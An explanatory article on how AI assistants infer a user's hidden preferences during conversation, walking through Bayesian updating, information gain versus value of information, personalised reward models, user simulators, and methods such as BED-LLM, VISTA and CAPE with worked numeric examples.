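# Inferring a user's hidden type during dialogue: how AI assistants gather information and what it costs the task

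## A user whose preferences are hidden

Preference elicitation means finding out what someone wants, either by asking them or by watching how they respond. An AI assistant faces this problem with every new user, because the same request can call for different replies. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who ask an assistant how best to treat lower back pain without saying who they are. One is a physical therapist, who wants anatomical detail and evidence-based protocols. The other is a patient with no medical training, who needs simple steps in plain language, so the best answer for one fails the other.

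A *user type* is the set of hidden facts about a user that determine which reply suits them. A type can be coarse. In one experiment in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), it is only whether a simulated student prefers stories or hands-on activities. A type can also be a long profile. Bose and colleagues describe each user by preferences over criteria such as level of detail, tone and use of analogies, and a typical user cares about only two to four of these criteria. The assistant's *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible types at a given turn. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick the next utterance, and in most of this research the policy is a trained language model.

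Researchers usually assume that the user's type stays fixed for the whole conversation. Wan and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation of their work, and Bose and colleagues do not consider users who have not yet formed the relevant preference.

### How a reply changes the belief

Suppose that a quarter of the people who ask about back pain are clinicians, so that the assistant starts with a belief of 0.25 in that type. It asks whether the user has clinical training. People misread questions and answer loosely, so suppose the reply is right 90% of the time for both types. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

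P(type | reply) = P(reply | type) × P(type) / P(reply)

Clinicians who answer "yes" make up 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 of all users, and patients who answer "yes" by mistake make up 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The probability that the user is a clinician is therefore 0.225 / 0.300 = 0.75 after a "yes" and 0.025 / 0.700, or about 0.036, after a "no". Although the answer is 90% reliable, a "yes" is still wrong one time in four, because patients outnumber clinicians three to one. If a second, equally reliable question also pointed to a clinician, the probability would rise to about 0.96, provided the errors in the two answers were independent. Repeating the same question would help much less, since a user who misread it once may well misread it again.

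The calculation fits on one line when there are only two types, but fifteen criteria with three possible answers each allow more than fourteen million profiles. Systems therefore use a *user model* to turn the conversation so far into a belief about the user's profile. Bose and colleagues use a small statistical model that exploits correlations between preferences, while Wan and colleagues prompt a second language model to estimate probabilities from the dialogue. Ideally, both methods would follow Bayes' rule, but a prompted language model may deviate from it.

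Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is. For a belief b over types u,

H(b) = −Σ b(u) log₂ b(u)

and the unit is the bit. Two equally likely types give an entropy of 1 bit, a 90/10 split gives 0.47, and certainty gives 0. In the back-pain example the assistant starts at 0.81 bits, and a "no" brings it down to 0.22. A "yes" leaves it at 0.81, because a 75/25 split is exactly as uncertain as a 25/75 split. The assistant has changed its mind about who is probably asking and is no surer than before. Entropy registers how sure a belief is and is blind to whether it is correct. Information gain, the usual score for a candidate question, is the fall in entropy averaged over the answers the user might give.

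### A decision process with a hidden type

The belief matters because the assistant has to act on it repeatedly. The standard model for sequential decisions is the Markov decision process, in which an agent at each step sees a state, picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state with some probability. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, part of the state is hidden and the agent must infer it. Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) models questioning a user as a POMDP. Some preferences affect the final decision far more than others, so choosing what to ask means weighing the effort of asking against the quality of the decision over a whole sequence of questions.

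In a dialogue the hidden state is the user type, the actions are the assistant's utterances, and the observations are the user's replies. The conversation so far is visible to everyone. In the version that Wan and colleagues set out, the type enters twice. It influences what the user says next, which is why replies carry evidence about it. It also determines the reward, since the same utterance is worth more to one user than to another. An assistant that does not know the type can only work with the average reward under its belief:

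R(b, a) = Σ b(u) R(a | u)

If the technical answer is worth 1 to the therapist and 0 to the patient, and the plain answer the reverse, then at a belief of 0.25 that the user is the therapist, the plain answer has an expected reward of 0.75 and the technical answer 0.25. After a "yes", the technical answer has an expected reward of 0.75 and the plain answer 0.25. The question itself earns no reward, so any value it has appears only in the reward for the answer that follows.

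In principle, an optimal policy under this formulation asks a question exactly when the expected improvement in later replies outweighs the drawbacks of asking. Computing such a policy exactly is feasible only for the simplest problems, and open-ended dialogue is too complex.

### Missing facts and hidden preferences

A request can lack a fact about the task, as when someone asks for a hotel booking without naming the city. It can also state the task completely but leave open what kind of answer the user would prefer, as a question about back pain does. *LHAW* (2026), a paper on long tasks with incomplete instructions, similarly separates requests that are unsolvable until the assistant obtains critical information from requests with several valid readings, whose different answers may each be complete. The paper includes preference elicitation in the second group.

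Failure to discover a preference is harder to notice than failure to obtain a fact. A booking cannot go through without the city, but a clinical lecture delivered to a frightened patient may be accurate and complete, so checking the facts would not reveal the problem. Tests for missing facts are therefore easier to build, but success on them does not show that an assistant can discover preferences. Bose and colleagues accordingly distinguish their work from benchmarks such as MediQ, in which a model must identify missing information about a patient.

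Real requests contain both kinds of gap. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examines 176 pairs of first and final queries that three junior researchers gave an AI research agent over two weeks. The first query lacked scope in 45% of the pairs, terminology in 37%, and preferences (such as comparison criteria or answer format) in 33%. About a fifth of the first queries lacked more than one of these. Three people are too few to establish general rates, but it is plausible that these gaps overlap in other users' requests too.

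Some experiments fall between inferring a user's type and finding a missing fact. In an exercise-recommendation task by Wan and colleagues, a simulated user has 20 attributes, including lifestyle and health conditions, and a fixed rule uses them to determine which of eight recommendations is correct. The hidden facts are about the user, as with a type, but there is only one right answer, as with a missing fact.

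### Training on human feedback

Developers train most assistants to respond to users through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three basic steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, in which people choose the better of two replies to a prompt, and train a *reward model* to predict those choices. Finally, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

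The reward model normally rests on the Bradley–Terry formula,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the score of a reply and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Nothing in the formula refers to the person who made the choice. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, show what follows when one user prefers a formal reply and another a casual one: the two signals cancel, both replies receive nearly the same score, and the model serves neither user.

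When users are split unevenly, such training is better described as aiming at the majority than at the "average user" researchers often mention. If three quarters of the raters are patients and always prefer the plain answer, the formula scores that answer about 1.1 points higher, and a policy that maximises the score will give it to everybody, including therapists. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes the same point with a 60/40 split between people who like direct answers and people who want caveats.

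The proof behind these examples comes from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which showed that a single reward model trained on many people's comparisons ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each reply by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. The score doesn't depend on how strongly they prefer it. The paper's example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers come mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who depend on the grant.

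One remedy is to give each user a personal reward function. Lee and colleagues combine shared components, each scoring a style such as concision or formality, and weight them differently for each user. Estimating the weights requires a few of the user's past choices, which a first-time user doesn't have. Judging replies for individuals is also hard. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the strongest model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy in every domain.

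An assistant has to learn a new user's type from the conversation, and the standard training recipe has a further limitation here. As Lambert explains, it treats one prompt and one reply as a complete episode. Raters must then compare a clarifying question directly with an answer, and they have no good way to choose between them. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) point out that the rater would need to see how the user responds to the question and how the assistant uses that response. They therefore collect preferences between whole conversations and train the policy on those. This allows a question to be rewarded for leading to a better outcome, but the only training signal comes at the end of the conversation, so the algorithm must determine which earlier turns contributed to that outcome.

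### Simulated users

Training an assistant on whole conversations requires someone for it to talk to. Almost all the research on learning a user's type relies on a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers use simulators because access to people is limited, while simulation is cheap, scales easily and exposes nobody to a half-trained model. Simulation also suits work on hidden types because the researcher wrote the simulated user's profile, and so knows the true type and can check the assistant's belief against it.

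The drawback of training with a simulated user is that the assistant adapts to the simulator. Suh and colleagues measured this by training copies of one small assistant that differed only in the simulator used. One simulator was a language model told to role-play a user, and the other was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Then 283 participants worked on writing tasks with two assistants side by side and picked the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained original, no better than chance, while the one trained with the more realistic simulator won 58.1%. Yet the first assistant's score with the role-playing simulator had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, so an evaluation that reused that simulator would have shown a large improvement.

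A second comparison shows where simulators go wrong. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. On a 0–100 index of resemblance to human users the best simulator scored 76.0, against 92.7 for people compared with one another. The simulated customers were too cooperative, and they gave their information up front. (The people were also acting from a script, so the distance from customers with real problems could be larger.)

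Volunteering information is the most damaging of these habits for preference elicitation. If a user reveals everything in the first message, the assistant has nothing left to ask about, so training shows no benefit from asking and test scores are too high for assistants that never ask. Wan and colleagues noticed that their simulated students often stated a learning style without being asked. Bose and colleagues instead instruct their simulated users to give minimal answers, which removes this distortion but makes every user equally reticent.

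### Two exploration problems

In reinforcement learning, *exploration* means trying something to see what it reveals. In *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds of exploration, using the example of an agent that must find treasure hidden in tall grass. The treasure's location changes each time. The agent can search the grass, or it can first climb a mountain to see where the treasure is and then walk straight to it. Locating the treasure on a given occasion is exploration within the task. Learning, over many rounds of training, that the climb is worth the initial effort is what they call meta-exploration. Agents trained with existing methods often never learned to climb.

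Within a conversation, the assistant must find out who the user is, and can ask clarifying questions to do so. During training, the learning algorithm must discover that asking them increases reward. It can discover this only if the policy sometimes asks a useful question, makes good use of the reply, and collects a higher reward at the end. A question in a real conversation takes the user's time, but a bad conversation during training uses only computation, so the algorithm can try many strategies that no user should have to sit through.

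An assistant could learn when to ask questions by optimising the final reward alone, since the best policy under that reward already asks whenever asking is worthwhile. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that this can take an extreme amount of experience when the required strategy is complicated. Curiosity rewards, which the policy receives during training for learning about the user, are meant to shorten the search. If an assistant never asks questions, its transcripts alone will not show whether it correctly learned that asking is not worthwhile in its setting or never came across a worthwhile question in training.

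## Choosing a question by what its answer would tell

Most questions an assistant could ask a new user would waste the user's time. There are two established ways to score a question in advance. One measures how much the reply would reduce uncertainty about the user, and the other measures how much the reply would improve the result. The two scores often agree, but they can rank questions in opposite orders.

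### Two scores for a question

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed the first score in 1956 as a way to compare scientific experiments. A question to a user is a small experiment, since the assistant does not know the reply in advance and can learn from it. If b is the current belief and b′ is the belief after reply o to question q, the *expected information gain* is the average fall in entropy:

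EIG(q) = H(b) − Σ P(o | b, q) H(b′)

The sum runs over the possible replies. An equivalent form measures the uncertainty in the reply instead of the uncertainty in the type:

EIG(q) = H(o) − Σ b(u) H(o | u)

The first term is how unpredictable the reply is now, and the second is how unpredictable it would still be if the user's type were known. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film recommender that asks about ice cream. The reply is hard to predict, so the first term is high. But knowing the user's taste in films makes the reply no easier to predict, so the second term is equally high and the reply would tell the recommender nothing about that taste.

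The second score, *value of information*, goes back to the decision analyst Ronald Howard in 1966. It compares the best expected reward after hearing the reply with the best expected reward available now:

VOI(q) = Σ P(o | b, q) max R(b′, a) − max R(b, a)

Each maximum is over the actions a that the assistant could take. A question has value only if some reply would change what the assistant does. If the probabilities are correct, the value is never negative, because the assistant can always ignore the reply.

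*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to clarifying questions. In its example, a user requests a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more, no matter how uncertain the assistant is about the food.

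### When more information is worth less

Suppose a user belongs to one of four equally likely types, A, B, C and D. Plan X suits only type A, while plan Y suits B, C and D. A suitable plan earns a reward of 1 and an unsuitable one earns 0. If the assistant asks nothing, it should choose Y, which has an expected reward of 0.75.

One possible question separates A and B from C and D. It splits the possibilities in half, so it gains 1 bit, the most a yes/no question can gain. If the user is C or D, plan Y is sure to suit them. If the user is A or B, each plan has an even chance of suiting them. The expected reward is still 0.75, the average of 1 and 0.5.

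Another question separates A from everyone else. Its answer is easier to predict, so it provides only 0.81 bits of information. But the answer determines which plan to choose, which raises the expected reward to 1.

The ranking stays the same if only 90% of replies are correct. The assistant then gives X to the type-A users who answer correctly (0.225 of all users) and Y to the other users who answer correctly (0.675), for a total of 0.90.

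| Question | Information gain | Expected reward | Information gain, replies 90% reliable | Expected reward, replies 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A or B against C or D | 1 bit | 0.75 | 0.53 bits | 0.75 |
| A against the rest | 0.81 bits | 1 | 0.41 bits | 0.90 |

Even the better question doesn't help the assistant choose a plan if replies are too unreliable. Three quarters of users need plan Y, so when replies are right 75% of the time or less, a reply pointing to A is too weak to justify switching from Y. The assistant should choose Y whatever the reply, even though a 75% reliable reply still provides 0.14 bits of information about the user.

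### Answers that pay only together

Value of information also has a weakness when the assistant considers one question at a time, because two answers may be useful only together. Suppose that an assistant is booking a hotel for the user and a friend. Separate rooms are right if exactly one of them is an early riser, and a shared room is right otherwise. The right booking earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. If each person is equally likely to rise early or late, independently of the other, either booking has an expected reward of 0.5. Learning only one person's habits leaves it at 0.5, because the other's are still equally likely to match or differ. Learning both people's habits raises it to 1.

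Each question therefore has zero value on its own. If asking carries any penalty, an assistant that asks only when the next answer alone is worth more than the penalty will ask neither question. An assistant that chooses questions by information gain will ask both, since each answer provides 1 bit.

The sequential treatment of preference elicitation by Boutilier avoids this trap in principle, because it scores a question together with everything that might follow. In a simple version of such a problem, where c(q) is the cost of a question, the value of a belief is

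V(b) = max { max R(b, a), max [ −c(q) + Σ P(o | b, q) V(b′) ] }

The first option is to act now, and the second is to ask the best available question and continue from the new belief. If each hotel question costs 0.1, asking both is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, against 0.5 for booking at once. (An assistant that will serve the same user on many tasks can spread the cost over all of them.)

The value of a belief is hard to compute because it depends on the values of all the beliefs that could follow it, and the number of these multiplies with every further question. In Boutilier's model the states and actions are also continuous, which rules out the standard methods for solving POMDPs.

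Information gain can stand in for looking ahead and takes less computation. It credits a question for what it reveals before that information helps with the task, but it also credits information that never helps, as with the question that splits the four types evenly. The early credit is a strong argument for rewarding an assistant during training for what it learns about the user, because if the assistant asks one hotel question in one practice conversation and the other in the next, the final reward will show no benefit from either.

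### Language models as a source of questions

Both scores require a set of possible types, a set of questions, and the probability that each type would give each reply. Older methods mostly worked in narrow domains where researchers could define these in advance. Language models can supply them for open-ended conversation, although the first systems used only part of the calculation.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, did without it. Their method, GATE, prompts GPT-4 to ask informative questions and then to predict the user's choices from the transcript. They tested it with 388 people on article recommendations, rules for valid email addresses and the ethics of stealing bread. Up to five minutes of yes/no questions led to better predictions than a paragraph people wrote about their preferences, though the study was too small to establish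 the difference for the ethical questions. People do not always know their own preferences well enough to write them down. One participant, for example, wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu.

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) presents OPEN, a system that uses a formula to choose questions and GPT-4 to word them. GPT-4 first names ten features of news articles that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science. A statistical model estimates each feature's weight and how uncertain that estimate is, then finds the comparison with the highest information gain, which GPT-4 turns into a readable question. With about 40 people in each condition, OPEN's questions led to better predictions of people's choices than comparisons GPT-4 selected by itself. Predictions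 became significantly worse when participants had to interpret the feature lists themselves instead of reading GPT-4's questions.

OPEN considers only the next question, whereas *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) simulates several questions ahead. A language model proposes questions and sorts the remaining possibilities into those that imply "yes" and those that imply "no", then repeats this in each branch. The system asks the question with the highest expected information gain over the whole tree. Compared with direct prompting, the method raised the success rate by 38.1% on average across the game 20 Questions, simplified medical diagnosis and troubleshooting. However, it assumes that each possibility determines the reply, which is reasonable for "Is it a mammal?" but less so for questions about taste, where two people of the same type may answer differently.

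### BED-LLM step by step

BED-LLM, the method that Choudhury and colleagues propose, allows for such variation. It needs no extra training, and it repeats the same cycle at every turn:

1. The language model lists hypotheses that fit the conversation so far. In 20 Questions these are possible answers to the puzzle, and in a recommendation task they are descriptions of the user. The system checks each one against every earlier reply and discards any that would make an earlier reply too unlikely (a probability below 0.2). It treats the rest as equally likely.
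2. The model proposes a varied set of multiple-choice or yes/no questions.
3. For each pairing of a hypothesis and a question, the model estimates the probability of every possible reply.
4. From these probabilities the system computes the information gain of each question, and it asks the one with the highest score.
5. The system records the user's reply, keeps the hypotheses that still fit, and generates new ones.

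Suppose the answer to the puzzle is a man born in the 20th century. In an illustration by Choudhury and colleagues, the reply to whether he is European has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Knowing who he is would reduce that to 0.17, so the question gains 0.80 bits. The reply to whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal has an entropy of 0.89 bits, but knowing who he is would reduce that only to 0.88, so the question gains about 0.01 bits. A system that rated questions only by reply entropy would score the two about equally.

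Step 4 uses the form of the formula that measures entropy over replies. There are only a few possible replies, but practically unlimited possible descriptions of a person. When Choudhury and colleagues measured entropy over hypotheses instead, GPT-4o's success rate on animals fell from 93% to 70%. With another model, the slower calculation increased the time for 100 games from two and a half hours to more than 41.

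The main test was the game 20 Questions, with 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things as targets. A second copy of the language model answered the questions. The table shows how often GPT-4o identified the target, with standard errors of up to five percentage points.

| How the questioner chose | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Prompting with explicit reasoning | 62% | 63% | 49% |
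| Most even split of the hypotheses | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| BED-LLM, reply entropy only | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| BED-LLM, model picks the question by judgement | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| BED-LLM, no check against earlier replies | 25% | 52% | 19% |

Across six models and all three sets, BED-LLM beat direct prompting by an average of 37.4 percentage points. The formula accounts for only part of this gain. Without the check on hypotheses, GPT-4o did worse on the animals and things sets than it did with no formula. But good hypotheses and good candidate questions were not enough without the formula, because the model often failed to pick the best question on its own.

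The choice of question matters most when only a few questions are allowed. In a version of the game with 50 turns, the other methods narrowed the gap as they eventually solved the easier cases.

Preferences are a harder test than animals because questions about them have less clear-cut answers. Choudhury and colleagues had a language model describe each person's taste from the film ratings of 200 real people. Another model played each person, answered five multiple-choice questions and rated ten recommended films. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those from direct prompting, although direct prompting was a stronger baseline here than in 20 Questions. Choosing questions by reply entropy alone did no better than direct prompting. Since a model rated the recommendations, the result shows that BED-LLM was better at inferring a written profile, but not whether real viewers would like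 its films more.

### Where the estimates fail

The calculation depends on accurate probabilities, and language models often put too much probability on a few familiar possibilities. When Choudhury and colleagues sampled 200 hypotheses separately in one game of 20 Questions, a handful of famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh, made up most of the sample. BED-LLM therefore prompts the model for a varied list of hypotheses and ignores the probabilities the model assigns to them. Models also propose hypotheses that contradict earlier answers. In another game, GPT-4o-mini proposed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks after being told that the person was male.

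Asking can be worse than not asking if the assistant is overconfident in the reply. In the four-type example, suppose the assistant asks whether the user is type A and believes that replies are 90% reliable, when they are right only 60% of the time. It will choose plan X whenever the reply points to A, and will serve 60% of users correctly, compared with 75% if it had chosen Y without asking. The guarantee that information never has negative value holds only when the assistant knows how reliable the reply is.

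A second failure occurs when the true type is missing from the hypotheses. Suppose the user is type A but the assistant's list contains only B, C and D. All three hypotheses predict the same reply to the question that separates A from the rest, so the assistant expects to learn nothing from it and doesn't ask it, although it is the only question worth asking. Bayesian updating cannot raise A's probability from zero, so further questions can reduce the entropy to zero and leave the assistant certain of the wrong type.

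BED-LLM generates new hypotheses at every turn, so a type missing from one turn's list may appear in a later one. But the language model still has to generate that type, and in the film test the system aimed for as few as five hypotheses at a time. A small list can be enough to rank questions. In one game, the ranking of five candidate questions was already stable with ten hypotheses. But a stable ranking offers no protection if the ten hypotheses are all similar and none resembles the user.

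### Training a model to start broad

Scoring questions during the conversation is also slow. On the same 100 animals, one model took about two and a half hours with BED-LLM and 26 minutes with direct prompting. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a model in advance to ask questions in a sensible order.

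They start from a film viewer's complete profile. A large language model ranks the entries from general to specific and writes questions that would reveal them. The researchers then delete the entries step by step, starting with the most specific. Each deletion produces a training example, in which the model being trained receives the remaining profile and must produce the question that would recover the missing part. In reverse order, these examples lead from an empty profile to a full one, so the trained model asks first about genre and era, then about directors and tone, and finally about details such as special effects.

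In tests with simulated users, the trained model could ask up to ten questions, and the researchers compared the resulting profile with the true one. Training raised the score from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE, a measure of overlap in wording, and from 0.28 to 0.49 on BLEU, a similar measure. The researchers trained the user simulator on questions from the same process, which may favour a questioner that learned the same style.

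The method teaches the assistant to ask questions in a plausible order without calculating how useful any answer would be. Broad opening questions often divide the possibilities well, but in the four-type example, the question that splits the types evenly is useless. Scoring by overlap with a profile also gives credit for every recovered detail, whether or not it would change a recommendation.

### Counting only the uncertainty that matters

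*Targeted information gain* counts only what a reply reveals about the preferences that the assistant will need to predict. For a single target t,

gain(q) = H(t) − Σ P(o | b, q) H(t | o)

With several targets, the system combines their scores. The measure is called expected predictive information gain. In the four-type example, the natural target is which plan suits the user. The question that separates A from the rest then scores 0.81 bits and the even split only 0.31, so the system ranks the more valuable question first. The even split still scores above zero because its answer can tell the assistant more about which plan suits the user, even though it never changes the assistant's choice.

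*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) chooses survey questions by targeted information gain, which measures how much the answer to a candidate question would help to predict the answers to a set of target questions. A small network, trained on other people's surveys, converts a respondent's answers so far into a probability distribution over 32 numbers that summarise the person's values. The system draws 64 samples from this distribution, each a guess about the person's values. For each sample, simple statistical models predict the answers to the candidate and target questions. If these predictions vary together across the samples, asking the candidate question will help to predict the target answers.

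The system asks the highest-scoring question, updates the distribution and repeats. It stops when the best remaining question scores below a fixed fraction of the best score at the start. The researchers set this fraction using other respondents. After the questions end, a second network converts the estimated values into an adjustment to a language model's internal activations, so that the model answers as the person would.

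Xu and colleagues tested this on the recorded answers of 848 people in the US and UK to the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, politics and science. They measured how much asking questions improved the system's accuracy in predicting answers it had not seen, as a share of the improvement from using a respondent's full set of answers. One question gave 43.5% of that improvement, and two gave 70.1%. The system stopped after an average of 8.1 of the 131 available questions, when it had reached 93.5%.

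The main comparison was with computerised adaptive testing, a standard method for adaptive questionnaires. The version in this study places each person on a single scale, which is probably a poor summary of their views on religion, immigration and science together. It stops when it has located the person precisely enough. With its usual stopping rule, it asked 6.7 questions and achieved 31.2% of the improvement, and even its best rule achieved no more than 42.2%. The lead over the best rule looks smaller in absolute terms, at 1.65 percentage points of accuracy.

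VISTA also predicted better than adaptive testing on simulated food preferences, one of the other two datasets that Xu and colleagues used. After all 20 comparisons, VISTA had achieved 91.3% of the improvement that knowing the user's true tastes would allow, and adaptive testing 74.1%. Adaptive testing stopped sooner, however, after 10 comparisons rather than 14.7. The two methods performed similarly on a survey of opinions and beliefs about the world. VISTA stopped after about a quarter of the 33 questions with 62.5% of the improvement, and adaptive testing achieved 58.3% with nearly ten questions. All these tests involve choices between fixed answers, so they do not show which questions would best help an assistant write for someone.

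Targeting also brings back the problem of answers that are useful only together. If the target in the hotel example is the right booking, neither question alone provides any information about it, so the assistant again has no reason to ask either. This is less of a problem for a broad survey, because one answer usually helps predict several others. These overlaps also make it possible to stop early, and once a system has learned them, the rule for choosing questions can matter surprisingly little.

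## Inferring preferences that were never asked about

Bose and colleagues point out that people who want a detailed explanation often want worked examples too. An assistant with information about how often such preferences occur together can ask about one and adjust its estimate of the other. A few answers may then be enough to estimate a long profile, including preferences the user never mentioned.

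### How one answer bears on another question

Suppose that half of all users are formal and half are casual. Definitions appeal to 80% of formal users and 20% of casual ones, and a structured layout appeals to 90% of formal users and 30% of casual ones. Before any question, the chance that a new user wants a structured layout is 60%. If the user asks for definitions, the probability that the user is formal rises from 50% to 80%, and the probability of wanting a structured layout becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. If the user turns definitions down, it falls to 0.42. In general,

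P(v | answers) = Σ P(k | answers) P(v | k)

where v is a preference the assistant has not asked about and k runs over the types.

The formula assumes that the type explains the whole connection between preferences. Under this assumption, once the assistant is certain that a user is formal, an answer about definitions doesn't help it predict the user's layout preference any further. The types must also differ on both preferences for one to help predict the other. If formal and casual users liked a structured layout equally often, asking about definitions wouldn't help the assistant predict whether a user wants one.

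### Types, positions and prompted models

The simplest user model is a list of types with a probability for each, which statisticians call a mixture model. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) uses 2,058 types, each the detailed profile of a real American survey participant. GPT-5-mini estimated in advance how someone with each profile would answer 91 questions about values. When a new person answers a question, the system uses these estimates to update the probability of each profile by Bayes' rule. Grouping the profiles into about 200 clusters barely changed the accuracy.

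Some people are only moderately formal, and a short list of types describes them badly. A continuous model gives each user a position in a space instead. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, applied this idea to the reward models used in RLHF. One network, the encoder, reads a few comparisons that a user has made and returns a probability distribution over a vector z, the user's position. The reward model then scores replies for that position:

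P(A preferred to B | z) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the user added. The encoder and the reward model learn together. The encoder takes some of a person's choices as input, and the reward model predicts other choices by the same person. A penalty keeps the distribution over z close to a common starting point unless the choices justify moving it. The only extra data needed is a record of which choices came from the same person.

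Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who each judged replies by a single quality. When one kind of user cared about helpfulness and the other about honesty, a standard reward model predicted 50% of choices correctly and the personalised model predicted 75%. The researchers had kept only pairs of replies on which the users disagreed, so a model that scores replies the same way for everybody could hardly beat chance. With four kinds of user, the figures were 53% and 61%. In simulated robot tasks, choosing comparisons by information gain halved the number needed for the same performance.

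Xu and colleagues, who built VISTA on this method, warn that the encoder can learn to ignore the user, so they added a term to the training objective to prevent this. On the World Values Survey, using a person's own profile instead of somebody else's raised VISTA's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 6.6 points for a model that describes each user as a blend of learned prototypes. On a second opinion survey, the two models tied.

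A prompted language model, such as the one Wan and colleagues use, needs no data on other users because it already contains associations from its training text. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) uses a language model to supply the starting belief about a new user. This belief predicted the user's choices better than an uninformed one on every dataset, by 5 to 40 percentage points, before the system had seen any of those choices. It was less accurate than a belief learned from population data, mainly because the language model's estimate of average preferences was wrong. Replacing its estimate of how preferences vary around the average changed accuracy by at most 2 points.

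### CAPE, from profiles to a reply

Bose and colleagues' system, CAPE (Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation), first learns from complete profiles of other users. Each profile records a value for every criterion the person cares about and indifference for the rest. For each of the 15 criteria that apply to a problem, the researchers fit a linear regression that predicts a user's preference for that criterion from the other 14. Each of those 14 supplies two inputs, whether the user has answered a question about it and what the answer was, so each regression has 29 weights, including a constant. The experiments involve about 400 criteria, which gives about 12,000 parameters.

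The prediction for criterion c is a bell curve with

mean = μ_c · z and variance = zᵀ Σ_c z + σ²

Here z is the list of inputs, μ_c holds the learned weights, Σ_c expresses the remaining uncertainty about them, and σ² is the variation that the other preferences cannot explain. For a new user, every answer in z is blank. Each reply fills in two inputs, which can shift all the remaining predictions without changing the weights.

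CAPE can ask next about the criterion whose prediction is most uncertain, or about the one whose answer would most reduce the uncertainty of the other predictions, which is a form of information gain. The researchers selected a rule for each domain using validation data. After five answers, CAPE predicts the whole profile, including criteria it never asked about, and passes it to GPT-4.1, which writes the reply.

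In one example, two users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE asks both how much they want a conversational tone, on a scale from 1 to 5. User A answers 5, and CAPE then asks about humour and real-world examples. User B answers 1, and CAPE then asks about formal definitions, a structured format and comprehensive coverage. Each user has three true preferences, and CAPE finds all six, whereas a language model trained by reinforcement learning asks both users the same five questions and finds only one of them. CAPE had some luck with user B, whose profile doesn't mention tone. If the simulated user had expressed no preference about tone, CAPE would have had much less reason to ask about formal criteria.

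### What five questions added

The experiments cover medical exam questions, competition mathematics, social reasoning and common sense, with 100 problems in each domain and 50 simulated users per problem. The researchers tested CAPE on problems it had not seen in training. If a user cares about three of the 15 criteria, five random questions would reveal one of the three on average, and none about a quarter of the time.

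GPT-4.1 also rated how well each reply matched the user's preferences. In the table, 0 is the score of a generic reply and 100 is the score of a reply written with full knowledge of the user's profile.

| Method | Questions | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | 5 | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| Population average | 0 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
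| CAPE | 5 | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

CAPE, a small model, reaches 77% to 87% of the score possible with full knowledge. The population average, which assigns everyone the mean profile for the problem without any questions, already reaches 72% to 82%, so the five questions add only 4 to 6 points. Most of the benefit comes from knowing what people generally want from an answer to that problem.

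The prompted language model's low scores understate how useful questions are. It was instructed to leave out any preference the conversation had not revealed, so its profile was mostly blank, whereas the population average filled in every criterion. A fairer test of the correlations removes only them from CAPE. Without them, CAPE's score rose above the population average only very slowly as the number of questions grew.

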